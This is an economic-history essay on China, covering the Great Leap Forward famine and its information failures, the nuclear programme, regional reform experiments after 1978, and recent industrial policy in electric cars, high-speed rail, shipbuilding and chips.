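In the mid-1950s some leaders could still argue with Mao Zedong, the party's chairman. In 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai said Mao's plans for industry were too hasty. The next year the party branded half a million or more people as "rightists", according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. In early 1958 Mao made Zhou confess to excessive caution. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao promoted enthusiasts, while provincial leaders who hesitated lost their posts. Few officials dared object when he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake British industry within fifteen years.

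The party merged farms into communes of about 5,500 households. Farmers built millions of backyard furnaces and melted down their pots, tools and window frames to make steel, but produced mostly useless pig iron. They felled at least a tenth of China's forests for fuel. City officials told farmers to plough deeply and sow seed very densely, partly because Lysenko had taught that plants of the same species do not compete. In one year 41 million people, about a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming for furnaces, building sites and cities.

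Officials competed to report record harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of 15 tonnes per hectare, about what Lysenko had once promised Stalin. By September, officials in other provinces were claiming yields of 64 tonnes for wheat and 450 tonnes for rice. When Mao toured the countryside, villagers transplanted crops to the fields along his route to make the fields look densely planted.

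The central government did not fully believe these reports. In November the vice-premier for agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their output, Jilin by 13 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less grain. In 1959 farmers sowed 13 per cent less land with grain than in 1957.

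In July 1959, when party leaders met at Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, gave Mao a private letter. Peng praised the Leap's achievements but warned of waste and false reports, without mentioning famine. Mao took the letter as an attack and had the party condemn Peng. The campaign that followed punished more than three million party members. Seeing that criticism was punished, local officials kept hiding bad harvests and deaths. Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and again in 1960, yet China exported almost 7 million tonnes of grain in those two years.

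### How the famine became so deadly

Fan and colleagues inferred what each level of government knew about the famine from its decisions about grain. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. Officials in the worst-hit provinces were selling more back by 1959, but the central government did not start to favour those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not. But the figures would look the same if national leaders had known and put industry first. A few officials reported shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find their own solutions. In *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of the evidence, Ó Gráda (2011) blames "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" rather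 than a deliberate plan to starve people.

The way the state collected grain made the famine worse. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that villages as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass deaths. Unexpectedly, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person. The paper's explanation is that planners set quotas in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive areas.

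Suppose that people need 130 kilograms of grain a year to survive and planners intend to leave them 200. The planners expect a fertile county to grow 400 kilograms per person and a poor one 220, so they set quotas of 200 and 20. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, the fertile county grows 320 and keeps 120, while the poor one grows 176 and keeps 156. The average is still enough to live on, but people in the fertile county starve. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

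Provincial leaders' ambition added to the damage. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found that leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee took more excess grain than full members, who had less to gain from impressing their superiors. Political rank explains about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in the harvest to moving resources into industry and taking so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work well. Historians still disagree about how much the weather contributed.

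Most estimates of the death toll lie between 16.5 and 45 million. Demographers use censuses, surveys and local records to estimate how many people died, then subtract the number who would have died anyway. Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million in 1981, and Judith Banister 30 million in 1987. The historian Cao Shuji estimated 32.5 million. Frank Dikötter raised Cao's figure by about half, to at least 45 million, because party archives recorded more deaths than the local histories.

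Ó Gráda doubts Dikötter's figure because it assumes a normal annual death rate of only 10 per thousand, when the rate just after the revolution was probably about 25. In a country of 650 million people, raising the assumed normal rate by 5 per thousand lowers the estimate of excess deaths over four years by 13 million.

In one sense, the Leap decentralised power. In 1958 the central government handed most of its factories to the provinces, and thousands of communes ran their own affairs. But provincial and commune leaders were all trying to please Mao, so their mistakes did not cancel out. This is Sah's case of many ministers who follow the leader's line. Local conditions still made some difference. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* puts the deaths in Sichuan at 10.3 million, while Jilin, the province that exaggerated least, had only a modest famine.

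### Nuclear weapons and a satellite

China's weapons programme succeeded during the same period. Its scientists tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched a satellite in April 1970. They went from the first atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb in 32 months, whereas the United States had taken more than seven years.

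The Soviet Union helped China start its nuclear program. From 1955 to 1958 the two countries signed six agreements, which covered uranium mining, a research reactor and the training of Chinese physicists, among other things, according to the Wilson Center. Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012) argues that Khrushchev agreed to help because he needed Mao's support against rivals in Moscow, but that a crisis over Taiwan in 1958 alarmed him. In June 1959 he withdrew a promise to send a model bomb, and by August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home.

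Soviet leaders later said their aid had saved China's nuclear programme at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes this, pointing out that Soviet deliveries were often vague or never arrived. Shen and Xia still conclude that the aid laid the programme's foundation. For example, the enriched uranium in the 1964 bomb came from a plant that Soviet engineers had helped design.

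Scientists who had trained in the West were at least as important. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Qian Sanqiang had worked in Paris with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie for about a decade before he returned to China in 1948. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government suspected him of communism, held him for five years and let him leave in 1955. In 1999 China honoured 23 scientists for the bombs and the satellite, and 21 of them had studied abroad. Yu Min, one of the two who had not, did much to design the hydrogen bomb.

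The programme's political head, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, protected the scientists from the worst of the Leap. He obtained extra food for them during the famine, and in 1961 he issued rules that reserved five-sixths of researchers' working time for research rather than political meetings. But in 1968 a mob beat the missile engineer Yao Tongbin to death. Zhou ordered special protection for a list of leading weapons scientists only after this killing. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had proposed the satellite, killed himself that October after months of persecution.

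As in the Soviet Union, rulers could see whether a bomb exploded but could not easily check a harvest. Qian Xuesen developed missiles, which had to fly, but he also made a claim about farming that only had to please Mao. In June 1958 he wrote in a newspaper that fields could yield many times more grain if plants used more of the sunlight that reached them.

### The Cultural Revolution

Mao lost influence after the famine. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, urging students to attack officials and teachers whom he accused of betraying communism. Universities stopped admitting students, and when some resumed admissions in 1970, they chose applicants by class background and political record instead of by examination. The number of university students fell from 674,000 in 1965 to 48,000 in 1970. China trained no new postgraduates until 1978.

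Universities had admitted about 164,000 students in 1965, so four years without admissions deprived some 650,000 people of a university education, even assuming no growth in enrolment. When the entrance examination returned in late 1977, 5.7 million people competed for about 270,000 places. Those who missed university would have been experienced engineers and professors by the 1990s. The damage therefore lasted long after Mao's death in 1976, much as the dismissals of 1933 continued to harm German universities.

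These figures measure lost training rather than lost inventions. Some research continued, especially where the armed forces needed it. In 1967 the government began a secret search for a malaria drug to help its North Vietnamese allies. Four years later Tu Youyou's team in Beijing made a sweet wormwood extract that cleared the parasite from infected mice. This led to artemisinin, now a standard treatment, and Tu shared a Nobel prize for the discovery in 2015.

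### Organising by function or by region

After 1978, under Deng Xiaoping, the party began testing reforms in a few places before extending them. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, suggest why this worked in China but not in the Soviet Union. They treat a planned economy as a single firm. In a U-form organisation, each department performs one function everywhere. For example, one ministry supplies tractors to the whole country and another supplies fertiliser. In an M-form organisation, each division does nearly everything within its own region.

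The Soviet Union was mostly a U-form and China mostly an M-form. Soviet central planners set targets for about 12 million products, while Chinese central planners never handled more than 1,000 and left the rest to provinces and counties. *Coordinating Reforms in Transition Economies* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2007) reports that China's central statistical agency had 280 staff in 1981, while the Soviet one had 41,000 in 1987.

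A reform works only if its parts fit together. A Soviet farm that switched from grain to vegetables needed different machines, fertiliser, storage and transport, and had to deal with nine ministries to get them. In the model, each ministry reports to a single manager at the top, who tries to fit the parts together. If each report is accurate with probability λ, a sound reform that involves m ministries succeeds with probability λ^m. With nine ministries and a 90 per cent chance that each report is accurate, that is 39 per cent. A Chinese county government could see all the parts, so Qian and colleagues assume that it always fits them together.

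A region that needs little from the others can also try a reform alone. Suppose a country has 30 provinces and a reform has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. In the first year, each province that adopts it gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, after which everyone knows whether it works. Introducing it everywhere at once has an expected first-year loss of 120. Trying it in one province has an expected loss of 4, and the others can adopt it a year later if it works. If the chance of success is 80 per cent, the expected first-year gain is 180 from a nationwide reform and only 6 from a trial, so waiting is a mistake. In the full model, reforms also cost money to set up, and trials are worthwhile even when the odds of success are slightly better than even.

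Small trials are much harder in a U-form. If the tractor ministry alone changes its methods, planners must make the new methods work with the old ones in every other ministry, then redo this work when the others change. If one region tries the whole reform, all the ministries have to make exceptions for it while still supplying the rest of the country.

The U-form does better when people already know what works, because each ministry can specialise. Qian and colleagues give steel as an example. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tonnes in 1947 to 102 million in 1967, while China's rose from 13.3 million in 1969 to only 61.6 million in 1989. The comparison is rough because the two countries faced different conditions in different decades, but it fits the general pattern that central direction works best for catching up.

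The model leaves out fear and ambition because it assumes that all officials want what is best for the economy. This omission is serious because China was already organised largely by region in 1958, and that did not limit the scale of the Great Leap. A self-contained region can limit a failure only if other regions are free to reject the policy and its own officials can safely admit that the policy has failed.

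### Household farming and special economic zones

Both conditions were closer to being met when household farming returned. In the late 1970s a few counties in Anhui and Sichuan, two of the provinces worst hit by the famine, let families farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota. National policy still forbade this, but sympathetic provincial leaders protected the experiments. Other counties copied them when harvests improved. According to Qian and colleagues, 14 per cent of rural households farmed this way in 1980, 45 per cent in 1981, 80 per cent in 1982 and more than 98 per cent in 1984. The central government formally abolished collective farming only at the end of this process. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Mikhail Gorbachev offered farmers long leases nationwide at once in 1989.

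Household farming, higher state payments to farmers for grain and a doubling of fertiliser use all helped raise China's grain harvest by a third between 1978 and 1984. Household farming was not a new technology, but it freed millions of people to work in small rural factories, which competed with state firms.

The special economic zones applied the same method to foreign investment. In 1980 the government opened four on the south-east coast, at Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen. Foreign firms there could pay lower taxes, import parts duty-free and dismiss workers, which they could not do elsewhere in the country. A foreign factory needed land, labour, electricity and customs clearance all at once, and a zone's government could arrange most of these itself. In 1984, after Deng had visited the zones and approved of them, the government extended many of their rules to 14 coastal cities.

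Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, grew from about 300,000 people to more than 1.5 million within a decade, but the other special economic zones grew more slowly. Planners had chosen places with good access to foreign investment, so the same rules would have produced less growth inland. Most of Shenzhen's early factories assembled imported parts, which was catch-up rather than innovation.

Some experiments failed without doing much harm elsewhere. In 1983 the central government gave the island of Hainan special rights to import goods for its own use. Between January 1984 and early 1985 officials there imported 89,000 vehicles and resold many of them on the mainland at a large profit. The government dismissed the official in charge and took back some of the island's privileges, but reforms on the coast continued.

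### Freedom that the centre could withdraw

Sah and Stiglitz warned that delegation works like a polyarchy only if the person at the top firmly commits not to interfere. China's leaders made no such commitment. They appointed every provincial governor, and no court could stop them from ending an experiment.

National leaders had ended much the same experiment in Anhui before. In 1961, as the famine eased, Anhui's leader let families farm their own plots, and most villages in the province soon did so. Harvests recovered, but Mao regarded the practice as a return to capitalism. In 1962 the party dismissed Anhui's leader and restored collective work. When Anhui tried again in 1978, it had the same kind of regional government as in 1961, but the experiment survived because the national leaders had changed.

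The threat remained after 1978. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, opponents of market reform gained influence and officials began to close or restrict private businesses. The number of registered household businesses fell by about two million that year. Reform regained its pace only in 1992, after Deng toured Shenzhen and other southern cities to defend it. He was 87 and held no official post, yet the direction of the economy still depended heavily on him. By then, however, abolishing household farming would have angered hundreds of millions of people, which gave that reform some protection even without law.

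### A strength of autocracy or the gain from loosening it

Deng's government had some advantages that an elected one might have lacked. It could open a zone without a parliamentary vote and continue a trial for years without facing an election. It could also let some regions get rich before others, which voters in the poorer regions might have opposed.

Regional experiments do not require autocracy. Qian and colleagues compare China's method to American federalism, in which some states try a policy and others copy it if it works. Autocracy is also not enough to make such experiments work. Khrushchev reorganised the Soviet economy by region in 1957, and his successors reversed the change after they removed him. Later Soviet leaders had as much formal power as Deng, but their economy was built around specialised ministries and factories that often had no equivalent in other regions.

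Many of the party's reforms after 1978 removed its own restrictions. It let families farm, traders trade, students compete for university places and foreigners build factories. The gains from these changes are better evidence that the earlier controls had held back growth than that autocrats are especially good at promoting it. They also show that a ruling party can remove many such controls without giving up power, so economic freedom did not require democracy. It still depended on the ruler's permission, however. Anhui's farmers had eagerly taken up household farming in 1961, but they could not vote for a government that would allow it, and they got it back only after Mao died.

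## Chinese industrial policy in electric cars, ships, railways and chips

After 1978 the Chinese Communist Party let markets decide more and more of what the economy produced, but it kept choosing industries to favour, and did so on a much larger scale from the mid-2000s. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in the IMF working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, estimate that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land for these industries cost about 4 per cent of GDP a year. In 2024 that would have been about 5.4 trillion yuan, or $750 billion. China now makes more electric cars and ships than any other country and has most of the world's high-speed railway lines, but its most advanced chips are still years behind the world's best.

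### From a national plan to a local factory

China's leadership uses five-year plans to tell officials and state banks which industries it wants to grow. The plans no longer give every factory an output target, as Soviet plans did. Lower levels of government follow with plans of their own. After the 2006–2010 plan named shipbuilding a strategic industry, twelve provinces gave it a similar status, and sixteen did so under the next plan, according to Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*.

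In 2015 the government added a ten-year programme called Made in China 2025, which covered ten fields, including electric vehicles, ships, railway equipment and chips. A companion document, the "Green Book", set targets for how much of each market Chinese producers should supply. Officials stopped using the programme's name in public after the United States objected to it. But the support continued, and Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds that it now extends to more parts of the economy.

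Much of the money passes through government guidance funds. The state puts up part of each fund's capital, invites companies and banks to add the rest, and hires managers to choose the investments. By early 2020 there were more than 1,700 such funds. Their combined target was 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised less than half of that.

Cities and provinces play a large part in attracting factories by offering cheap land, loans and tax breaks. A new factory brings jobs and tax revenue, and may also help the careers of the officials who attracted it. Barwick and colleagues note that local officials' promotions often depend on meeting output and revenue targets. Scholars disagree about how much meeting these targets matters compared with personal connections, especially for the highest posts.

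An entrepreneur turned down by one city can try another, so the system has some of the advantages of Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. But the cities take their ideas from the same national list, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies* summarises research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, which found that cities did best when they supported industries where they already had some strength. In cities that just imitated others, firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity.

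Some of these policies correct a bias that the state itself created, since state-owned banks have long preferred to lend to state-owned companies. García-Herrero and Schindowski (2024) argue in *Unpacking China's industrial policy and its implications for Europe* that one aim of Chinese industrial policy is to give private firms fairer access to finance if they work towards the state's goals.

### Electric cars and batteries

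In the 2000s foreign brands dominated the Chinese car market. The government had long required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese companies, hoping the Chinese partners would learn to design good cars. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) cites a study that found the policy had backfired. The partners, mostly state-owned, earned good profits from Volkswagens and Buicks and had little reason to develop cars that would compete with them.

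Electric cars offered a way round the problem because they do not need a petrol engine, the part in which the foreign lead was greatest. Wan Gang, an engineer who had spent about a decade at Audi, urged this case on the government and became science minister in 2007. Two years later the central government began to subsidise electric buses and taxis in selected cities, and in 2010 it extended the subsidies to some private buyers. Few people wanted the cars, and sales grew quickly only after 2013, when the subsidies became more widely available.

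Subsidies for electric vehicles also led to fraud. In 2016 the finance ministry named five bus makers that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan. One of them, Gemsea in Suzhou, had claimed subsidies for more than a thousand buses that it had not finished building. Officials had been paying the subsidies once vehicles were registered, and registrations were easy to fake. The government then required most commercial vehicles to cover 30,000 kilometres before their makers could collect the money, and it tied the size of the subsidy to range and battery quality.

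The government also protected Chinese battery makers. Between 2015 and 2019 it kept a list of approved battery suppliers and subsidised only cars that used their batteries. The list left out the leading South Korean and Japanese firms. CATL, a private company founded in 2011, became the world's largest maker of car batteries in 2017.

Then the government exposed the industry to more competition. In 2018 it began phasing in a rule, adapted from one in California, that made carmakers either produce some electric cars or buy credits from firms that did. The same year it allowed foreign companies to own electric-car factories outright. Tesla built one in Shanghai in about a year, with loans from Chinese state banks. At the end of 2022 the central government stopped paying subsidies to buyers, although it kept a tax exemption. CSIS estimates that government support for electric cars between 2009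 and 2023 totaled about $231 billion, roughly half of it from this exemption.

The central government's main contribution was to create customers for electric cars before they were good enough to sell without support, and to keep doing so for thirteen years. Democracies can also sustain such support. Norway gave electric cars tax exemptions for even longer, under governments of the left and the right, and nearly all new cars sold there are now electric. Still, an elected government in China's position might have ended its support after the poor early sales or the fraud.

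Cities supported electric vehicles in different ways. Shenzhen replaced its entire fleet of about 16,000 buses with electric ones by the end of 2017. Shanghai gave electric cars free number plates, while buyers of petrol cars had to pay around 90,000 yuan for theirs at auction. In 2020, investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into the carmaker Nio, which was close to collapse.

Private firms developed most of the successful products. BYD, now the largest Chinese carmaker, started in 1995 as a maker of rechargeable batteries and entered the car business in 2003 by buying a small state-owned manufacturer. The big state carmakers had far better access to credit, but none became the leader in electric cars.

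Foreigners also contributed to China's electric car industry. The lithium iron phosphate battery, now used in most Chinese electric cars, came from John Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Texas in the 1990s. Chinese firms turned it into a cheap, safe product and put it into millions of cars. Tesla trained local suppliers and gave Chinese brands a popular car to compete with. Technology now also moves from China to foreign carmakers. Volkswagen has bought shares in the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, and Stellantis has bought shares in its compatriot Leapmotor.

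Official Chinese figures count battery cars, plug-in hybrids and a few fuel-cell vehicles as "new energy vehicles". In October 2026 these made up 64.3 per cent of the new vehicles that Chinese carmakers sold, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026). Exports in the first ten months of the year rose by 130 per cent to 4.61 million, compared with 2.6 million in the whole of 2025. Like South Korea's ship exports under Park, these sales are good evidence that the products are competitive, but they are weaker evidence of production costs because some of the sellers lose money.

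### Overcapacity and the price war

Sales inside China were falling at the same time. Chen (2026), in *China's NEV exports surge 144.7% in Oct*, reports that retail sales of electric and hybrid cars there were 13.7 per cent lower in October than a year earlier. The government had halved the tax exemption in January. The consultancy AlixPartners forecast that domestic demand for all cars would fall 27.7 per cent over the full year, according to Ren (2026), in *Will slowing car sales in China reignite brutal price war*.

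Chinese carmakers had built factories for a much larger market, and in 2024 they used only about half of their capacity. Profit margins in the industry fell to 3.6 per cent in early 2026, and only a fifth of dealers had made a profit in 2025, according to *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China’s Export Chaos* (Zhai, 2026).

A price war can last for years because closing a factory does not recover the cost of building it. Suppose the parts and labour for each car cost 80,000 yuan, the factory costs another 20,000 yuan per car, and the price has dropped to 90,000. The company loses 10,000 yuan on each car it makes but would lose 20,000 by not making it, so it continues, and its rivals do the same. In most markets, lenders eventually refuse to cover the losses and the weakest firms close.

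In China, a city may step in to save a carmaker before it closes, to protect jobs and tax revenue. Each city gains by keeping its own factory open and would rather closures happen elsewhere. Zhai considers this local protectionism the root of the problem. In 2026 the commerce ministry and other agencies told carmakers to stop undercutting one another abroad, but making a city give up its carmaker is harder.

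Some companies have failed anyway, including WM Motor, which entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2023. Others are merging slowly. *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the state-owned carmaker Changan is combining planning, finance and other departments of its Avatr and Deepal brands while keeping both brands.

Overcapacity partly results from letting many firms try different designs. The United States had hundreds of carmakers in the early twentieth century and only a handful by the 1950s. China's policy made it easy to start a firm but hard to close one, so the country funded the experiments and kept funding many of the firms that failed.

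### High-speed rail

The government needed fewer experiments to build railways, because high-speed trains had been running in Japan since 1964 and in France since 1981. In 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited foreign companies to bid for an order of 140 trains. Bidders had to work with a Chinese manufacturer and share their technology. The ministry allowed only two Chinese manufacturers to negotiate, so that foreign bidders could not play many local partners off against one another. Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier won contracts. Siemens asked for too much and won nothing, then returned the next year with a much lower price.

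A country with dozens of independent railway companies would have found it harder to strike such a bargain. This is one of the clearest advantages of centralized decision-making in the Chinese record. But the advantage depended on having one buyer for a huge order, and state railways in democracies are often the only large buyer too.

China opened its first line designed for 350 kilometres per hour, from Beijing to Tianjin, in August 2008. By the end of 2025 it had more than 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway, and had added about as much each year, on average, as Japan has in total. Californian voters approved a high-speed line in 2008, but it has not yet carried passengers.

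Part of the difference comes from the form of government. Urban land in China belongs to the state and rural land to village collectives, and residents have few ways to delay a project that the leadership wants. Good engineering management mattered too. The World Bank found in 2019 that Chinese high-speed rail lines cost about two-thirds as much per kilometre as those in other countries, and cited standard designs and the scale of the programme as important reasons. Spain, a democracy, has also built a large network at low cost.

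Haste and secrecy also harmed the railway programme. The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, lost his post in February 2011 and later received a suspended death sentence for taking bribes. That July, one high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. An official inquiry blamed badly designed signalling equipment and the officials who had approved it. Workers had buried part of the wreckage, and dug it up again after an outcry on social media. The government cut train speeds and checked the network, and in 2013 it abolished the ministry. Public criticism, which was freer online then than it is now, helped to correct the mistake.

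The debt is harder to judge. The national railway company owed more than 6 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 and made a profit of less than 4 billion that year. A railway can be worth building even if it loses money, because travellers save time and businesses gain customers. Counting such benefits, the World Bank estimated an annual return of 8 per cent on the network as of 2015. Those lines mostly connected large, crowded cities. Many later ones run through poorer, less populated regions, where provincial leaders lobbied for them, and their returns are likely to be lower.

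### Shipbuilding

China's shipyards produced less than 10 per cent of the world's ships at the turn of the century. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said China hoped to become the largest producer by 2015. A 2006 plan set output targets for 2010 and 2015, and the yards met both several years early. Barwick and colleagues examined what this success had cost.

The government did not publish its subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues had to infer them. They collected data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 and modeled how firms decide to open, invest, produce and close. If far more yards opened after 2005 than expected profits could justify, for example, something must have made opening one cheaper. They estimated the size of each subsidy this way, then used the model to simulate the world industry with and without it.

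Subsidies to Chinese shipbuilders totalled an estimated 624 billion yuan from 2006 to 2013, when the industry's revenue was about 1,360 billion. The last column of the table shows the shipbuilders' extra lifetime profit as a share of the subsidy's cost.

| Type of subsidy | Examples | Amount, billion yuan | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap land for new yards | 431 | 32% |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit | 156 | 50% |
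| Investment | Low-interest long-term loans | 37 | 74% |
| All three together | | 624 | 18% |

Every 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to shipbuilders' profits. Including the gains to Chinese shipowners, who could buy cheaper ships, raises this to 24 yuan. The combined return is lower than the return on any single subsidy because cheap land attracted inefficient yards, and the other two subsidies then helped keep them in business. From 2006 to 2013, 143 yards opened, compared with 64 in a simulation without subsidies.

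The policy succeeded in raising China's share of the world shipbuilding market, which was 42 per cent in those years and would have been 29 per cent without the subsidies. Around 70 per cent of the extra production replaced ships that South Korean and Japanese yards would have built. Each yuan spent on production or investment subsidies raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan, so the policy would also have satisfied an official whose promotion depended on output.

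The government could have achieved more with the same money. It handed out 90 per cent during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. Barwick and colleagues calculate that production and investment subsidies return 38 per cent in a boom and 70 per cent in a slump. After 2013 the government used a better method, concentrating its support on a "White List" of approved yards. But the list favoured state-owned companies, and of the 56 listed yards that Barwick and colleagues could study, only 31 were among the 56 most profitable.

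These figures depend on the model. If it underestimates the profits that yards expected during the boom, for instance, it will attribute the effects of their optimism to subsidies. The number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020, which fits the finding that the policy attracted many weak firms.

### Chips and export controls

In chips, China was trying to catch up with a fast-moving industry. In 2014 the central government set up a national fund, known as the Big Fund, to invest in Chinese chip companies. It raised 139 billion yuan in its first round, about 204 billion in a second in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024.

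Several large projects failed. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, announced plans in 2017 to spend more than 100 billion yuan on advanced chip factories, though its founders had no experience making chips. It attracted money from the local government and hired a former senior manager of TSMC, then collapsed in 2020 without selling a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed conglomerate that had bought companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds the same year.

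In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's chief executive, Ding Wenwu, and several people who had managed its investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, who had run Unigroup, and in 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that failures greatly outnumber successes in Chinese chips and aircraft. But a few large successes can make up for many failures, and Unigroup and the Big Fund also created Yangtze Memory, now a serious competitor in storage chips.

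From 2019 the United States restricted what Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, could buy, and in 2022 it extended the restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry. The most damaging restriction is on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use this light, and it may not sell them to China.

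Chinese factories have to use older machines that print chips with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They can still print fine patterns by splitting each one into several exposures, but every extra step costs money and can go wrong. If four extra steps each ruin 5 per cent of the chips, only 81 per cent survive.

SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has gone further with this method than many outsiders expected. Shilov (2026) reports in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that SMIC's newest process packs transistors about as densely as one TSMC introduced in 2020, but does not match modern processes in speed or efficiency. Huawei used it for the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor launched in late 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the processor's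 performance to that of a three-year-old flagship phone.

In late 2025, meanwhile, TSMC began mass-producing chips with a process several generations newer. At the end of 2026 China is therefore roughly three to six years behind in the most advanced chips, depending on whether one compares finished chips or manufacturing processes. It is further behind in lithography machines. Chinese companies have reportedly started to mass-produce their own machine that uses 193-nanometre light, but none sells one that uses extreme ultraviolet light.

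China also cannot make enough advanced chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia's AI chips than any lack of design skill. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's revenue was about ten times that amount in the third quarter of 2025.

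The export controls make it hard to judge the policy. The gap would probably be smaller without the controls, because they deny Chinese firms the best equipment. But they also gave Chinese equipment makers customers, which subsidies had failed to provide. Before 2019, Chinese chip factories usually preferred proven foreign machines. Once they could no longer rely on getting these, they had to buy local machines, report the faults and help to fix them.

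### Subsidies and productivity

These four industries are among the most prominent that the government has chosen to support. Branstetter and colleagues studied firms listed on Chinese stock exchanges to see whether subsidies make companies more productive in general. Listed firms have had to disclose direct government subsidies since 2007, and the total they received rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018.

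Less productive firms tended to receive more subsidies, and their productivity then grew more slowly than that of other firms. Even subsidies labelled as support for research or better equipment had no positive effect on productivity. Subsidised firms also employed slightly more people, which suggests that officials often had jobs in mind.

Branstetter and colleagues caution that their results are largely descriptive. If officials rescue firms that are already in decline, slow growth afterwards may come from the decline rather than the money. Their data also omit cheap loans and land, and cover only listed firms, which are mostly large and mature. Research on a government fund for small technology companies has had mixed results. One team found that its grants led to more patents, new products and exports. Another used the fund's internal records to compare applicants close to the cut-off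 for a grant, and found no effect on patenting or survival. The second study is more convincing, because firms just above and just below the cut-off should be similar.

Subsidies can also reward firms for appearing to innovate. When the Chinese government cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold, many reached it partly by relabelling other expenses as research.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues used company accounts and land records to measure support across the whole economy, then estimated how much labour and capital it had misdirected. Subsidies made some industries too large, while trade barriers and regulations kept others too small. They estimate that these policies together reduce total factor productivity by about 1.2 per cent. This means that output is about 1.2 per cent lower every year than it could be with the same labour and capital, not that growth is slower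 by that amount. The loss is smaller than the 4 per cent the support costs, because a subsidy mostly moves money from taxpayers to companies, and only the misuse of labour and capital is a loss to the country as a whole.

An industry can lead the world even if the policy that supports it makes the country less productive. Suppose 950 of a country's 1,000 workers each produce goods worth 100 a year, while the other 50 work in efficient shipyards and produce 110 each. The government then pays new shipyards a subsidy of 30 per worker, and 50 people move there from other industries. Each produces ships worth only 80 a year, but the subsidy raises the new yards' income to 110 per worker, so they are profitable.

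| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Output of ships | 5,500 | 9,500 |
| Output of everything else | 95,000 | 90,000 |
| National output | 100,500 | 99,500 |

Shipbuilding grows by 73 per cent and may overtake every foreign rival, but national output falls by 1 per cent because each of the 50 workers used to produce 20 more elsewhere. People can see the new ships but not the goods the workers would otherwise have made.

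### Learning, spillovers and security

Defenders of industrial policy reply that such calculations leave out its main benefits, one of which is learning. If experience later makes all 100 shipyard workers in the example 10.5 per cent more productive, national output recovers to what it would have been without the subsidy, and any further improvement would raise output above that level. Standard estimates of misallocation omit this effect because they hold each firm's technology fixed.

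How much firms learn from experience depends on the industry. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that Chinese shipyards' costs fell as they gained experience, probably because most of them built simple cargo ships to old designs. Too few yards had orders for the most advanced ships to test whether building those lowered costs. Battery makers had more to learn because their technology was newer. The average price of a battery pack fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese firms were responsible for much of the later decline. Some of the decline would have happened without Chinese subsidies, since Japanese and South Korean companies were also improving their batteries.

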